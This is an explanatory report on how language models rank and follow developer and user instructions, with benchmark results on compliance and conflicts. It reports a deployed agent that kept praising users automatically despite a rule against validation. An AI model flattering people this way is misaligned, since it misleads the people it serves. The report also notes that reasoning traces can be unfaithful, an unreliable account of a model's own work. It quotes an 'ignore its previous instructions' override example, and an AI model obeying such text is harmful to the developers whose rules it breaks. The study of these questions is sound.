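# How reliably language models follow added instructions, and how their reasoning can be checked against them

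## What counts as an instruction, and whose comes first?

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing the text it is given, and its developers train it to act as one party in a conversation. Most businesses rent access to a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of training their own. They shape its behaviour by telling it in ordinary language what the product is for, what tone to take and what to refuse. Users then add their own requests, some for a single answer and some meant to last. Whether the model does everything it is asked depends first on which parts of the text count as instructions, and on whose instruction takes priority when two conflict.

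For example, a shop might run a support assistant on such a model. The shop's programmers give it three rules: refunds over 100 dollars go to a human, replies stay under 120 words, and the assistant never promises a delivery date. A customer who checks on parcels several times a week adds another: "if I paste an order number, give me only its status". The shop's rules are developer instructions, meaning text that a product's builder places before the conversation. The customer's rule is a user-added rule, meaning a standing instruction about how the model should handle certain cases rather than a single request. It is also conditional, because it changes the model's replies only when the customer pastes an order number.

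### One text, marked by role

The model receives instructions and all other text together in one context, the text it reads before it writes. For the shop's assistant, this includes the shop's rules, the customer's messages, the assistant's earlier replies and whatever the order database returned. Labels show who contributed each piece. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, every message has a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the business that builds the product, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages come from the model, and tool messages from programs that the model calls, such as the shop's order lookup. The application sets the roles, so the model cannot relabel its own text as a developer message.

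Role labels don't reliably show where a message came from. Developers also use the user role to pass data to the model, and they may send "assistant" messages that the model did not generate. The model cannot determine whether there is a customer separate from the developer. The customer usually sees only her own messages and the replies, and may not know that the shop's three rules exist. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI truncates it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice. A rule removed this way has no authority, because the model never receives it.

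### Where users leave standing rules

Many products let users add instructions on a settings page. ChatGPT has custom instructions and memory, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats as features of the product rather than the model. Its personalization menu also lets users pick a base style and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Coding tools have rule files. Cursor, a code editor built around language models, can add rules stored with a project, such as "run the tests before you commit", to the context when the model starts work. Users can also type "from now on" in the middle of a chat, as the shop's customer did. Such a rule lasts until the conversation ends, unless a memory feature saves it.

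Under the Model Spec, an instruction takes its authority from the message that contains it. If the shop's software copies a customer's saved preferences into the developer message, the model has no formal ground for ranking them below the shop's own rules. If the customer types the same words into the chat, they rank as user instructions. If a coding agent opens a rule file by calling a tool, the text arrives as tool output, which has no authority by default. OpenAI softened this default in October 2025, so that in some cases a model may treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, where this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The same sentence from the same person can therefore rank differently depending on how the product's builder passes it to the model, and the person who wrote it will rarely know which rank it has.

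### OpenAI's chain of command

An instruction hierarchy is the order of authority that decides which of two conflicting instructions prevails. OpenAI calls its own the chain of command. It has had five levels since September 2025, when the company renamed the top one and set it above the system level:

1. Root: rules in the Model Spec itself that nobody can override, mostly prohibitions.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary by product or by kind of user, for instance by age.
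3. Developer: instructions from the business that builds on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using the product.
5. Guideline: defaults that give way even to a hint.

Quoted text, tool output and the model's own earlier messages rank below all of these. They have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

The current edition of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganization around five underlying values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists an updated chain of command among the changes, but the ranking itself seems to be the same. The newsletter writer thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".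 The more detailed wording of October 2025 is therefore still a fair guide to how the ranking should work.

Under that wording, the model first gathers every candidate instruction from the Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It then discards any instruction that conflicts with the letter or implied intent of a higher one, that a later message at the same level contradicts or makes irrelevant, or whose author seems to have made a mistake (such as forgetting a "not"). The model follows the rest. If it cannot carry out one of them, it should say so and follow the others, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. Lower-level text should not influence how the model reads higher-level text, so a customer should not be able to persuade the assistant to reinterpret the shop's refund rule.

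The bottom two levels contain the defaults that a user may change. Context can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI puts truthfulness and objectivity at user level, reasoning that the model should shift its factual stance only when the user has visibly asked it to. The October 2026 edition keeps this rule, though it drops most of the detailed style guidance and so leaves tone and format more to the individual user. In one of its new examples, a user who mentioned in an earlier conversation that he is a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give him the arguments of both sides, because his remark was information about him and not a request for partisan coverage. The new edition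 also moves the principle of controlling side effects, such as deleting files or sending mail, from root to user level, so a user can explicitly override it.

OpenAI says it ranks developers above users because it trusts the market to make developers less competitive if they impose overly restrictive rules on their customers. This argument is reasonable for rules that customers can notice, such as a refusal to discuss refunds. It is weaker for rules they can't notice, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that users may be unaware of developer messages.

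The ranking alone does not settle conflicts between a person's standing rule and the same person's later request, since both have user authority. At equal rank, the later instruction normally wins. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes how the October 2026 edition handles this. A user has told the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask once, then place the order if he confirms the exception. If he wants cupcakes for his child's school class, it should not ask at all, since the rule was about impulse. thezvi accepts this as a valid option but thinks people should be able to bind themselves more tightly, with real friction before the model sets the earlier rule aside. The shop's customer could face a milder version of this conflict. If she pastes an order number and writes "why is this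 so late?", her standing rule calls for only the status, while her question calls for an explanation. The later message probably wins, but that is a judgment about what she meant, and a test that scored the reply against the literal rule would fail the sensible answer.

thezvi also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so that neither the model nor a reader learns what to do in the difficult cases. And the Spec is a target. By OpenAI's own account its production models do not yet fully match it. OpenAI reported overall compliance in March 2026 of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole document, personality and tone included, and cannot be read as rates for conflicts between developer and user.

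### Anthropic's operators and users

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026. It distinguishes between Anthropic, operators and users. Operators are businesses that build on Claude, such as the shop. They usually write their instructions in the system prompt, which serves the same purpose as OpenAI's developer message. Anthropic roughly gets the most trust, followed by operators and then users, but Anthropic says explicitly that this order is not strict.

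Claude should treat an operator much as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer. It should follow an odd or restrictive instruction without asking for the reason if a legitimate business could plausibly have one. For example, it should follow a shop's instruction not to promise delivery dates, because the shop plausibly doesn't want to be held responsible for the carrier's delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Claude should trust users as it would an adult member of the public, and operators can expand or restrict what users may change.

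Users have some protections that no operator can remove, so this is not a ranking. An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not direct it to work against them. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should also point them to emergency help when a life is at risk, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

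thezvi describes the contrast as one between rules of action at OpenAI and an emphasis on character and virtue at Anthropic. For a shop's support desk the two overlap more than this suggests. OpenAI also keeps some rules out of the developer's reach, at root and system level, and it also wants the model to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. But the starting points differ. OpenAI's model begins from the level at which an instruction stands, whereas Claude weighs how far to trust this operator with this instruction. One consequence is practical. A ranking often lets an outsider work out the correct response in advance and score the model against it. Where the right answer turns on degrees of trust, two careful graders can disagree.

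### Compatible, gap-filling and conflicting rules

Suppose the customer had asked for replies under 50 words. The shop's limit is 120, so a 40-word reply satisfies both. When a customer's request is compatible with the developer's instructions, both companies want the model to follow both, so it doesn't have to decide which comes first. It can still fail by losing track of one instruction among several.

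The shop's programmers wrote nothing about how to answer a bare order number, so her actual rule doesn't conflict with their instructions. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should follow it, as it should any user instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to help with requests the operator's instructions don't cover, using judgment about what falls within the spirit of those instructions.

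It is harder to decide whose instruction comes first when a user's request conflicts with the spirit of the developer's instructions but not their wording. In one example from the OpenAI document, the developer of a recipe app wrote only that the assistant provides recipes and culinary advice, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The developer didn't explicitly forbid this, but the compliant response is to politely offer cooking tips, because the request goes against what the developer evidently wanted. The same reasoning would count against the shop's customer if she asked for a football score at the end of every reply.

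A user's rule conflicts with a developer's instruction when the model cannot follow both, as when a customer says "always tell me which day my parcel will arrive" and the shop has told the assistant not to give delivery dates. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the developer's instruction takes priority and the user's rule no longer applies. The Spec's examples include a store's assistant that declines to sell a competitor's product, and a car dealer's bot that a user tells to ignore its previous instructions and sell him a car for a dollar. Another example shows that the model can still help while declining. A student demands a step-by-step solution from a maths tutor whose developer has forbidden giving solutions away. The compliant reply starts on the problem with him and asks whether he has an idea how to turn its description of a garden into an equation. Claude should likewise follow the shop's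 instruction about delivery dates, and should tell the customer that it cannot give them. But it should not follow an instruction to claim that no refunds exist, because Anthropic does not let operators use Claude to deceive customers in ways that harm them.

A single rule can also move from one case to another during a conversation. "Give me only its status" is harmless until the customer pastes an order number and asks for a 140-dollar refund. Following her rule literally would then prevent the handover to a human that the shop requires. Or the database may return "arriving Thursday" as the status. The shop's programmers probably never considered whether repeating a carrier's estimate counts as a promise, so the model has to guess what they would have wanted. Checking a user-added rule only when the user adds it is therefore not enough, because the conflict may appear only in a particular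 turn, with a particular order.

### Traces, checkers and judges

Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply. This reasoning trace is the obvious place to look for evidence that an instruction influenced the reply. If the trace contains "the refund is 140 dollars, so this goes to a human", the model appears to have applied the shop's rule. That inference holds only if the trace is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the response, and a model can produce a plausible trace that does not. OpenAI also shows developers and users at most a summary of the trace, partly for competitive reasons and partly because the raw version may contain material that breaks the Spec.

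Checking the output avoids some of this. A programmatic checker is code that decides whether an output satisfies an instruction. It can count words to check the 120-word limit, and compare the refund with 100 to check whether the case should have gone to a human. Delivery promises are harder to check this way. "You'll have it in time for the weekend" contains no date, so a search for dates would miss it. For such rules, the shop can use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the instruction and the reply and decides whether the reply complies. The judge can recognize a paraphrased promise, but it can misread either text, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

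Researchers usually report the results as a compliance rate, the share of responses that satisfy an instruction. The rate depends heavily on whether they count each instruction separately or require a response to satisfy all of them. For example, a reply that grants the 140-dollar refund and promises no date, but is too long at 130 words, satisfies two of the shop's three rules but counts as a failure if all three are required.

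## How often do models follow developer instructions that nothing contradicts?

Most developer instructions are never contradicted. For example, when a customer asks where her parcel is, the shop's rules about refunds, reply length and delivery dates apply, and nobody wants the model to break them. The rate at which a model follows all the instructions in such easy cases is the baseline for harder ones, and it is lower than the usual scores suggest.

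Scores usually measure how often a model follows a single rule. Suppose a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, and one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance that a response satisfies all ten rules is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The chance that five responses in a row all satisfy them is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. For all ten rules to hold in 95% of responses, the model would need to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

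Ten rules is only somewhat more than most prompts contain. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts from two public galleries of custom assistants, OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, and found an average of 5.1 guardrails in each prompt. They counted only rules with an objective pass or fail, such as responding in English, and excluded instructions such as being humorous, so the prompts contained more instructions than this average. If a model followed each of five such rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all five in about 77% of responses.

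### Adding rules until the model fails

Mu and colleagues also measured how pass rates change as the number of rules grows. They added between one and 20 rules to the prompt of a text adventure about pirates in Amsterdam. Each rule told the model to output particular text under a particular condition. They then sent messages that triggered the rules one by one and checked the replies with simple code. A run passed only if the model followed every rule, and they did 100 runs for each number of rules. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, all did reasonably well with a few rules. Their pass rates all approached zero as the number rose, although o3-mini did better than the rest. The test contained no conflicting requests, hostile users or tools.

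The researchers suggest that too many guardrails overwhelm a model's "working memory". That may be right, but the collapse could also happen because a run with 20 rules gives the model 20 chances to fail. A model that followed each rule 86% of the time, regardless of how many other rules it had, would pass only about 5% of those runs. The collapse therefore shows that models don't reliably follow every rule in a long list, but not that each rule becomes harder to follow when others are added.

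The same team ran an easier test, with short writing tasks and up to three precise, compatible constraints in the system message. GPT-4o passed 78.1% of these cases, DeepSeek R1 74.7% and o3-mini 93.8%. Some models followed a constraint less well in the system message than in the user's message. Failures at this level depend a good deal on a model's training, and not only on its size. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on realistic system prompts and on pairs of better and worse responses, its score rose from 66.2% to 83.8%, above the 77.0% of GPT-4o mini.

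### Longer prompts from real products

Real prompts are usually less tidy than the artificial pirate game. For *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), trained annotators refined 500 system messages from online logs and prepared five user turns for each. GPT-4o, one of the two strongest models tested, satisfied 87.1% of the constraints that applied, but it satisfied every constraint in only 76.4% of turns. That share rose to 77.8% when excluding the turns in which the user contradicted the system message, about a fifth of the total. Turns involved only 2.4 constraints on average, fewer than the shop's three rules.

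Agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps and call other programs, usually receive much longer instructions. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) contains 707 test cases built from the prompts of 50 agents, including Cursor. The average case has 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval, an older benchmark whose instructions average a few dozen words, but 58.5% on AGENTIF. Of the models tested, o1-mini satisfied the most constraints (59.8%), and none satisfied every constraint in more than 27.2% of cases.

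The form of a rule also mattered. o1-mini followed plainly stated rules 59.8% of the time, rules that depended on a condition 37.5% of the time, and rules conveyed only through examples 80.8% of the time. Showing the model a correct reply may therefore work better than describing one, at least for layout rules that an example can illustrate.

Models had become much stronger by late 2025, and *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on a harder set of 217 programming tasks, run inside three coding tools (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid). Rules reached the model from the system prompt, project files, tool descriptions, saved memory and the user's request, and the curators made sure none conflicted. Each task had an average of 32.7 yes-or-no checks. Three LLM judges applied them to the full record of the agent's work, so an agent could deliver working code and still fail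 for breaking a rule along the way. Each model passed between 80% and 86% of the checks. The share of tasks in which a model passed every check ranged from 9.7% for Doubao-Seed-1.8 to 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Failures cluster

These results are poor, but far better than they would be if models failed each rule independently. The table's last column shows the expected result in that case, calculated by raising the rate per rule to the power of the average number of rules.

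| Test | Model | Rules per case | Rules followed | Cases with every rule followed | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2.4 | 87.1% | 76.4% | 72% |
| Qi and colleagues | o1-mini | 11.9 | 59.8% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| Ding and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.7 | 85.6% | 28.1% | 0.6% |

The expected figures are rough because cases differ in how many rules they contain, and the two agent tests leave out conditional rules that nothing triggered, so many cases had fewer applicable rules than the average. But this cannot fully explain the gap between the expected and observed figures. Even with half as many rules per case, the expected figures would be about 5% for o1-mini and 8% for Claude Opus 4.5 if the models followed each rule independently of the others.

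More likely, failures cluster in particular cases. Some tasks are easy throughout, while others contain something the model misreads. A single mistake can also break several rules at once, as when a badly formed tool call fails both a format check and a content check. GPT-4o's failures in SysBench conversations also cluster, but less strongly. It met every requirement for the first 2.7 of five turns on average, compared with the 2.4 expected if failures occurred independently at its overall rate.

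The 60% and 8% figures in the ten-rule example are probably too pessimistic for a real prompt with the same rate per rule, but the remaining failures recur on the same kinds of request. If the shop's assistant tends to promise dates when customers mention a birthday, it will do so for most of those customers. Five clean replies to the same ordinary question would not reveal this, so the shop would learn more from sending five different questions.

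Because failures cluster, a model can also pass a larger share of checks in one setting but complete a smaller share of tasks there without any breach. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 89.3% of checks in Kilo and 84.4% in Claude Code, but it completed 20.0% of tasks without any breach in Kilo and 28.4% in Claude Code. Its failures in Kilo were apparently less concentrated in particular tasks, though the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty. Which figure matters depends on the product. One slightly long reply among several good ones does little damage, but one refund that bypasses the human reviewer can be expensive.

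The strict count calls for caution because it compounds the grader's mistakes as well as the model's. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of satisfied checks, independently of each other, about 28% of faultless runs with 33 checks would be marked down. Ding and colleagues had people audit a sample of the checks and found over 95% of them sound, but that still leaves room for error across 33 checks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 25.9% and 31.3%, depending on which of their three judges graded it. Errors in the test probably explain some of the gap between these scores and 100%.

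The team also told models which checks they had failed and let them start again. The share of the selected tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 completed without breaking a rule rose from 38.4% to 45.6%, and ChatGLM-4.6's share rose from 21.4% to 38.2%. So the models had simply overlooked some of the rules. The researchers attribute the failures that Claude Opus 4.5 could not fix to deeper flaws in its logic, but faulty checks would also produce failures that the model could not fix.

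### Correct answers that break the rules

Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, tested thirteen models on whether their answers were right and whether they followed instructions. The researchers work at Yellow.ai, a company that builds customer-service assistants, and took 600 queries from its internal benchmark. The models played one of five roles, such as an IT support agent. They were given reference material to answer from and instructions about scope, format, tone and procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses and counted violations.

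GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, had the fewest violations with 660, an average of 1.1 per reply. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most with 1,330. These counts don't show what share of the rules each model followed. Claude Sonnet 4 came third with 731, but it counted its own violations, which is a reason not to make much of small differences near the top.

Models with fewer violations also tended to answer more accurately, but there were large exceptions. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both gave correct answers 86% of the time, but GPT-4.1 mini committed 1,077 violations, nearly 50% more than Claude Sonnet 4. Tripathi and colleagues say a correct answer must also follow all instructions, but that is hard to reconcile with these counts, so the accuracy figures probably reflect only whether the facts were right. The shop could therefore verify that every order status is right and still not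 know how often the assistant breaks its rules.

### An audit of rules about manner

Word limits and forbidden phrases are easy to check. Developers also write rules about manner, such as being warm without flattering. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a 2027 conference paper by Nepal, Soh and colleagues, examined how well a deployed agent followed such rules in a 2025 trial.

The agent ran on GPT-4o and led young adults through four sessions of reflection on their careers. A comparison group answered nearly identical questions in a written survey. The team ran the trial twice and rewrote the system prompt in between. In the first version, the agent was a facilitator that was supposed to ask one question at a time, gather at least fifteen answers per session, make suggestions and praise sparingly. In the second, it was a conversation partner that had to keep replies to one or two sentences,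 ask gently challenging follow-up questions and not "automatically validate everything the user says".

Nepal and colleagues then labelled all 17,930 turns of the conversations. Two people labelled a sample of 200 turns to confirm that the categories were usable, and language models whose labels agreed well enough with theirs labelled the rest. For each turn by the agent, the labels recorded whether it contained any of nine moves, including praise, advice, challenges and demands for a decision.

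The agent's behaviour changed when the rules covered something countable, such as reply length. Under a new two-sentence cap, its average reply shrank from 3.8 sentences to 2.3. It kept to the cap in 72% of replies, and most of the others were one sentence too long. The first prompt asked for advice and the second did not, and the share of turns containing advice fell from 20% to 8%. In the second study, the agent used the scripted ending in 98% of sessions.

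Praise fell from 84% of turns but still appeared in 51.7%, despite the explicit warning against being overly agreeable. The label is broad, and about 40% of the cases were brief openers such as "Great", but even without those the agent praised participants in roughly a third of its turns. The team had set no limit on praise, so the rate alone can't show whether the agent broke the rule. But praise came in about half of turns whether the participant had explored an option, described a hard day or typed a few words, and rose to 67% only after a commitment. Because it depended so little on what participants wrote, the praise was automatic in the sense that the prompt ruled out.

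Asking the agent to challenge participants had no visible effect. The agent raised a doubt or counterpoint in 1.1% of turns under the first prompt, which did not ask for this, and in 1.2% under the second, which did. More than half of the participants in the second study were never challenged during the programme. The two human coders agreed less on this category than on any other, partly because it was rare, but the labels would have to be badly wrong for the agent to have complied regularly.

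The agent followed only rules that people could check by counting, and it failed to follow some of those. It asked several questions at once in 39% of its turns when the team had told it to ask one at a time, and in 42% when that rule was removed. Only 7% of sessions in the first study reached the required fifteen responses.

The first study recruited students and the second a national sample, which weakens the comparison between the prompts. The drop in praise may be partly due to the change in participants as well as the wording. The change in participants is less likely to explain why the rate of challenge stayed flat, because it would have had to cancel the instruction's effect almost exactly.

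In the trial, people who talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans than those who filled in the survey. The amount of praise they received did not predict any outcome. Of the agent's behaviours, only repeated pressure to decide was associated with greater doubt, which the agent applied because its script told it to obtain a decision at each step. This is a single correlation among 32 tests, and hesitant people naturally attracted more requests to decide. But if the pressure did cause the doubt, the agent did harm by following an instruction. A compliance rate would not reveal that harm, because it measures only whether the model did what the developer wrote and not whether the instruction was a good one.

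### Why checkable scores can mislead

Several test designers deliberately choose rules that are easy to grade. IFEval leaves out instructions such as writing in a funny tone, Mu and colleagues used only objective guardrails, and Ding and colleagues required a clear yes or no. This is sensible, since vague checks produce noisy scores. But a developer who uses the scores to predict how well a model will follow a whole prompt is assuming that models follow ungraded rules as reliably as graded ones.

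Suppose a prompt contains eight countable rules, which a model follows 98% of the time, and two rules about manner, which it follows 30% of the time. The model would score 98% on a test of only the countable rules, but its average across all ten is 84%. If failures were independent, only about 8% of replies would follow every rule.

Such failures are also hard to see. Anyone who knows the word limit can tell that a 300-word reply is too long, but readers can easily miss that a model left out a challenge it was told to make. Nepal and colleagues suspect that training adds to the problem, because companies reward models for behavior that the companies can score. If so, models could get better at following countable rules without improving in manner.

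It is uncertain how general this split is. The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) reports that models on SysBench generally found constraints of role and format easier than constraints of action and style. This agrees with the audit, although a required action is often easy to count. The AGENTIF results are mixed. o1-mini did better on formatting rules than on rules that need an understanding of meaning (66.1% against 59.1%), while Qwen3-32B did worse on them (57.7% against 62.5%). The rules that need an understanding of meaning cover completeness as well as tone, so they do not test manner alone. Still, the results suggest that models can follow rules a word counter cannot check, and that the near-total failure of "gently challenging" may be specific to that behaviour or to GPT-4o.

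One response is to rewrite rules about manner so they can be checked by counting. Nepal and colleagues propose replacing the ban on being overly agreeable with a limit of one affirming clause per turn, and no praise in a turn that asks for a decision. They promise that someone will notice when a model breaks the new rule, but not that the model will follow it any better. None of the wordings they had tried got a model to challenge the user, so they would give a second model the single job of raising one counterpoint per session.

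### How much newer models improve

Later models tend to do better on the same tasks. In Yellow.ai's test, GPT-5 committed 41% fewer violations than GPT-4o. In OctoBench, MiniMax-M2.1 passed 83.9% of checks, against 80.3% for its predecessor MiniMax-M2, and the share of tasks completed without a breach rose from 9.8% to 18.2%. A small rise in the pass rate per rule can produce a large rise in clean results because the rates compound across rules. But in OpenAI's own figures for compliance with its Model Spec, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points below the older GPT-5 Thinking.

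The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, so Claude Opus 4.5's 28.1% is a poor estimate for the stronger models that have followed it. To complete nine in ten OctoBench tasks without a breach, a model would have to pass about 99.7% of its checks if its failures were independent. Failures cluster, which lowers that requirement somewhat, but Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.6%. The evidence on manner is older still, since the audit covers only GPT-4o, and Nepal and colleagues present their rates as a dated baseline for others to measure again. A shop that changes models can repeat the measurement on its own transcripts once it has decided what counts as a breach of each rule.

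## What happens when a user's rule conflicts with the developer's?

The shop has told the assistant to pass refunds over 100 dollars to a human. Suppose a customer then types "approve refunds up to 300 dollars yourself" into the chat. OpenAI and Anthropic both want the shop's instruction to take precedence, but that doesn't settle how much of the customer's rule still applies.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a formal answer. They work at OpenAI and needed a definition of the correct outcome in order to train models on conflicts. They start with the set of all possible replies, B₀, and go through the sources of instructions from the highest authority to the lowest. Each source allows a certain set of replies, Cᵢ. If some of the replies still available belong to Cᵢ, the model keeps only those. If none do, the model ignores that source and keeps what it had:

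Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Any reply left at the end is correct. An 80-dollar refund is below the 100-dollar threshold above which the shop requires a human, so the assistant can approve it and follow both rules, assuming the shop lets it issue refunds at all. A 140-dollar refund has to go to a human, so the assistant can't approve it and sets the customer's rule aside. A 350-dollar refund is above the 300-dollar limit in her rule, so her rule doesn't apply. The rules therefore conflict only between 100 and 300 dollars, and an assistant that rejected her rule outright would be wrong about the 80-dollar refund.

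Taken literally, the formula treats all of a role's instructions as a single set, so one impossible request from the customer would also cancel her harmless rule about order numbers. Guo and colleagues say the model should ignore only the conflicting instructions, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to each instruction separately.

The formula also depends on everyone knowing which replies an instruction allows. If the customer asks for two $70 refunds instead of one for $140, granting them would follow the wording of the shop's rule but probably not its intent.

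Under this definition, a model can fail by breaking the developer's instruction or by ignoring a user's rule that was compatible with it. Most published scores count only the first kind of failure.

### Contradictory format rules

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on conflicts between instructions that code can check. The researchers combined 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of contradictory constraints, such as English or French, all capitals or all lower case, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. They put one constraint in the system message, which carries the developer's instructions in this test, and the other in the user's message with the task. They also tested each pair with the positions swapped, for 1,200 cases in total. They had chosen constraints that models follow well in isolation, and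 the six models satisfied them 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict.

When the user's constraint conflicted with the system message's, the models satisfied only the system message's in an average of 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of replies. The rate was 40.8% for GPT-4o, 29.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised GPT-4o's rate from 47.0% to 63.8% with short prompts, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% with longer, more natural ones.

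The models seldom mentioned the contradiction. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of replies, and Qwen2.5-7B almost never did. Even when Llama 3.1 70B acknowledged a conflict, it wrongly followed the user's constraint more often than it followed the system's (37.7% against 30.7%). GPT-4o hardly ever followed the user's constraint after acknowledging a conflict, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI's training on the hierarchy. But about half of the GPT-4o replies that acknowledged a conflict satisfied neither constraint.

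The models also favored some constraints over others. To measure this, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in the user's message, in both orders, without ranking them. They calculated a bias score by taking the difference between the rates at which a model followed each constraint and dividing it by their sum. A score of 0 means no preference, while 1 or −1 means that the model always makes the same choice. Scores above 0.5 or below −0.5 were common. All six models preferred lower case to capitals, texts of ten or more sentences to very short ones, and leaving a keyword out to putting it in.

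A model's habit can look like respect for the developer's authority. A model might, for example, write in lower case whatever anyone tells it. If the developer asks for lower case and the user asks for capitals, the model appears to obey the developer perfectly. If they swap requests, it never obeys the developer. Its average score across both arrangements is 50%, as if it respected the developer half the time, although the developer's authority made no difference to any reply. A company that deploys the model sees only one arrangement. If the company's rules happen to match what the model would have done anyway, it will see high compliance and may conclude that the model puts the developer's rules first, until it writes a rule that goes against the habit.

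The low scores in this test may partly reflect the order of the constraints. The user's constraint always came later and next to the task, so a model that favoured the most recent text would have seemed to favour users. The models could also rank instructions when the prompt made the ranking explicit. When the researchers labelled the two constraints and added a line saying that Constraint 1 overrides Constraint 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 20.3% to about 77%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 14.2% to between 76% and 80%. It made little difference whether the line was in the system message or the user's. The models' main weakness was therefore that they did not treat a message's role as a strong sign of its priority. In the conference version of the paper, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) add that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus swayed the models more than roles did. The shop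 can't use these labels, because it can't number rules that its customers haven't written yet.

### Newer models and a wider range of rules

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026) is a broader test. It includes 499 conflicts between system and user messages, along with 299 controls. In the controls, the developer's rule stays in place and the user asks for something compatible with it. The team ran 32 model configurations five times each and graded the replies with code and, where code was not enough, an LLM judge. The judge agreed with human labels on all 300 replies in a validation sample.

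On average, the models followed the developer's rule in 84.6% of conflicts and passed 96.6% of the controls. The 12-point gap is a rough estimate of the conflict's effect, because the controls use different requests. Among the models reported in detail, GPT-5.4 followed the developer's rule in 98.3% of conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1% and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%.

These figures are far higher than those in *Control Illusion*, and newer models probably handle such conflicts better. But the two tests' scores aren't directly comparable. In *Control Illusion*, a model had to write in French or capitals to pass, so a refusal counted as a failure. Many of the newer test's rules are prohibitions, which a model can satisfy by refusing.

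Some rules held much better than others. The models stayed within the topics the developer allowed in 97.1% of cases. When the developer wanted certain details from a record included and the user asked to leave them out, the models followed the developer in 68.7% of cases. A ban on one named tool held in 89.5% of cases, but a ban on all tools held in only 53.2%, perhaps because companies train their models to call tools whenever these would help. This suggests that it is safer for the shop to ban the refund tool by name than to ban all tools.

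Users rarely challenge a rule openly, and an indirect conflict can be harder to notice. In one scenario, the developer bans the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". The models averaged 85.8% on direct challenges and 83.1% on indirect ones. The difference was larger for Grok 4.20, which fell from 96.3% to 86.3%. A customer who writes "can I have my 140 dollars back tonight?" may therefore get past the shop's rule more easily than one who tells the assistant to approve the refund on its own.

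The wording of the developer's rule mattered more. McCauley and colleagues stated the same rules plainly, then with added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override them, and finally with a scripted refusal as well. The table covers the 99 conflicts they tested with all three wordings.

| Model | Plain rule | Rule that anticipates overrides | With scripted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
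| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| GLM 5 | 80.1% | 99.1% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

To pass with the scripted refusal, a model had to follow the rule and decline in the prescribed words. DeepSeek V3.1's drop to 41.1% may therefore mean it declined in its own words, which many shops would accept. The average gain of 15 points from the middle wording is large for such an easy change.

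### When there are more than two ranks

A product can have more ranks than developer and user. Head office, a regional manager and a branch might each give the shop's assistant rules, and some coding tools already read rule files at several levels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested models on instructions with up to twelve ranks. Message roles can't express that many, so the researchers put all the conflicting instructions in one message, tagged each with a number, and told the model to follow the one with the lower number.

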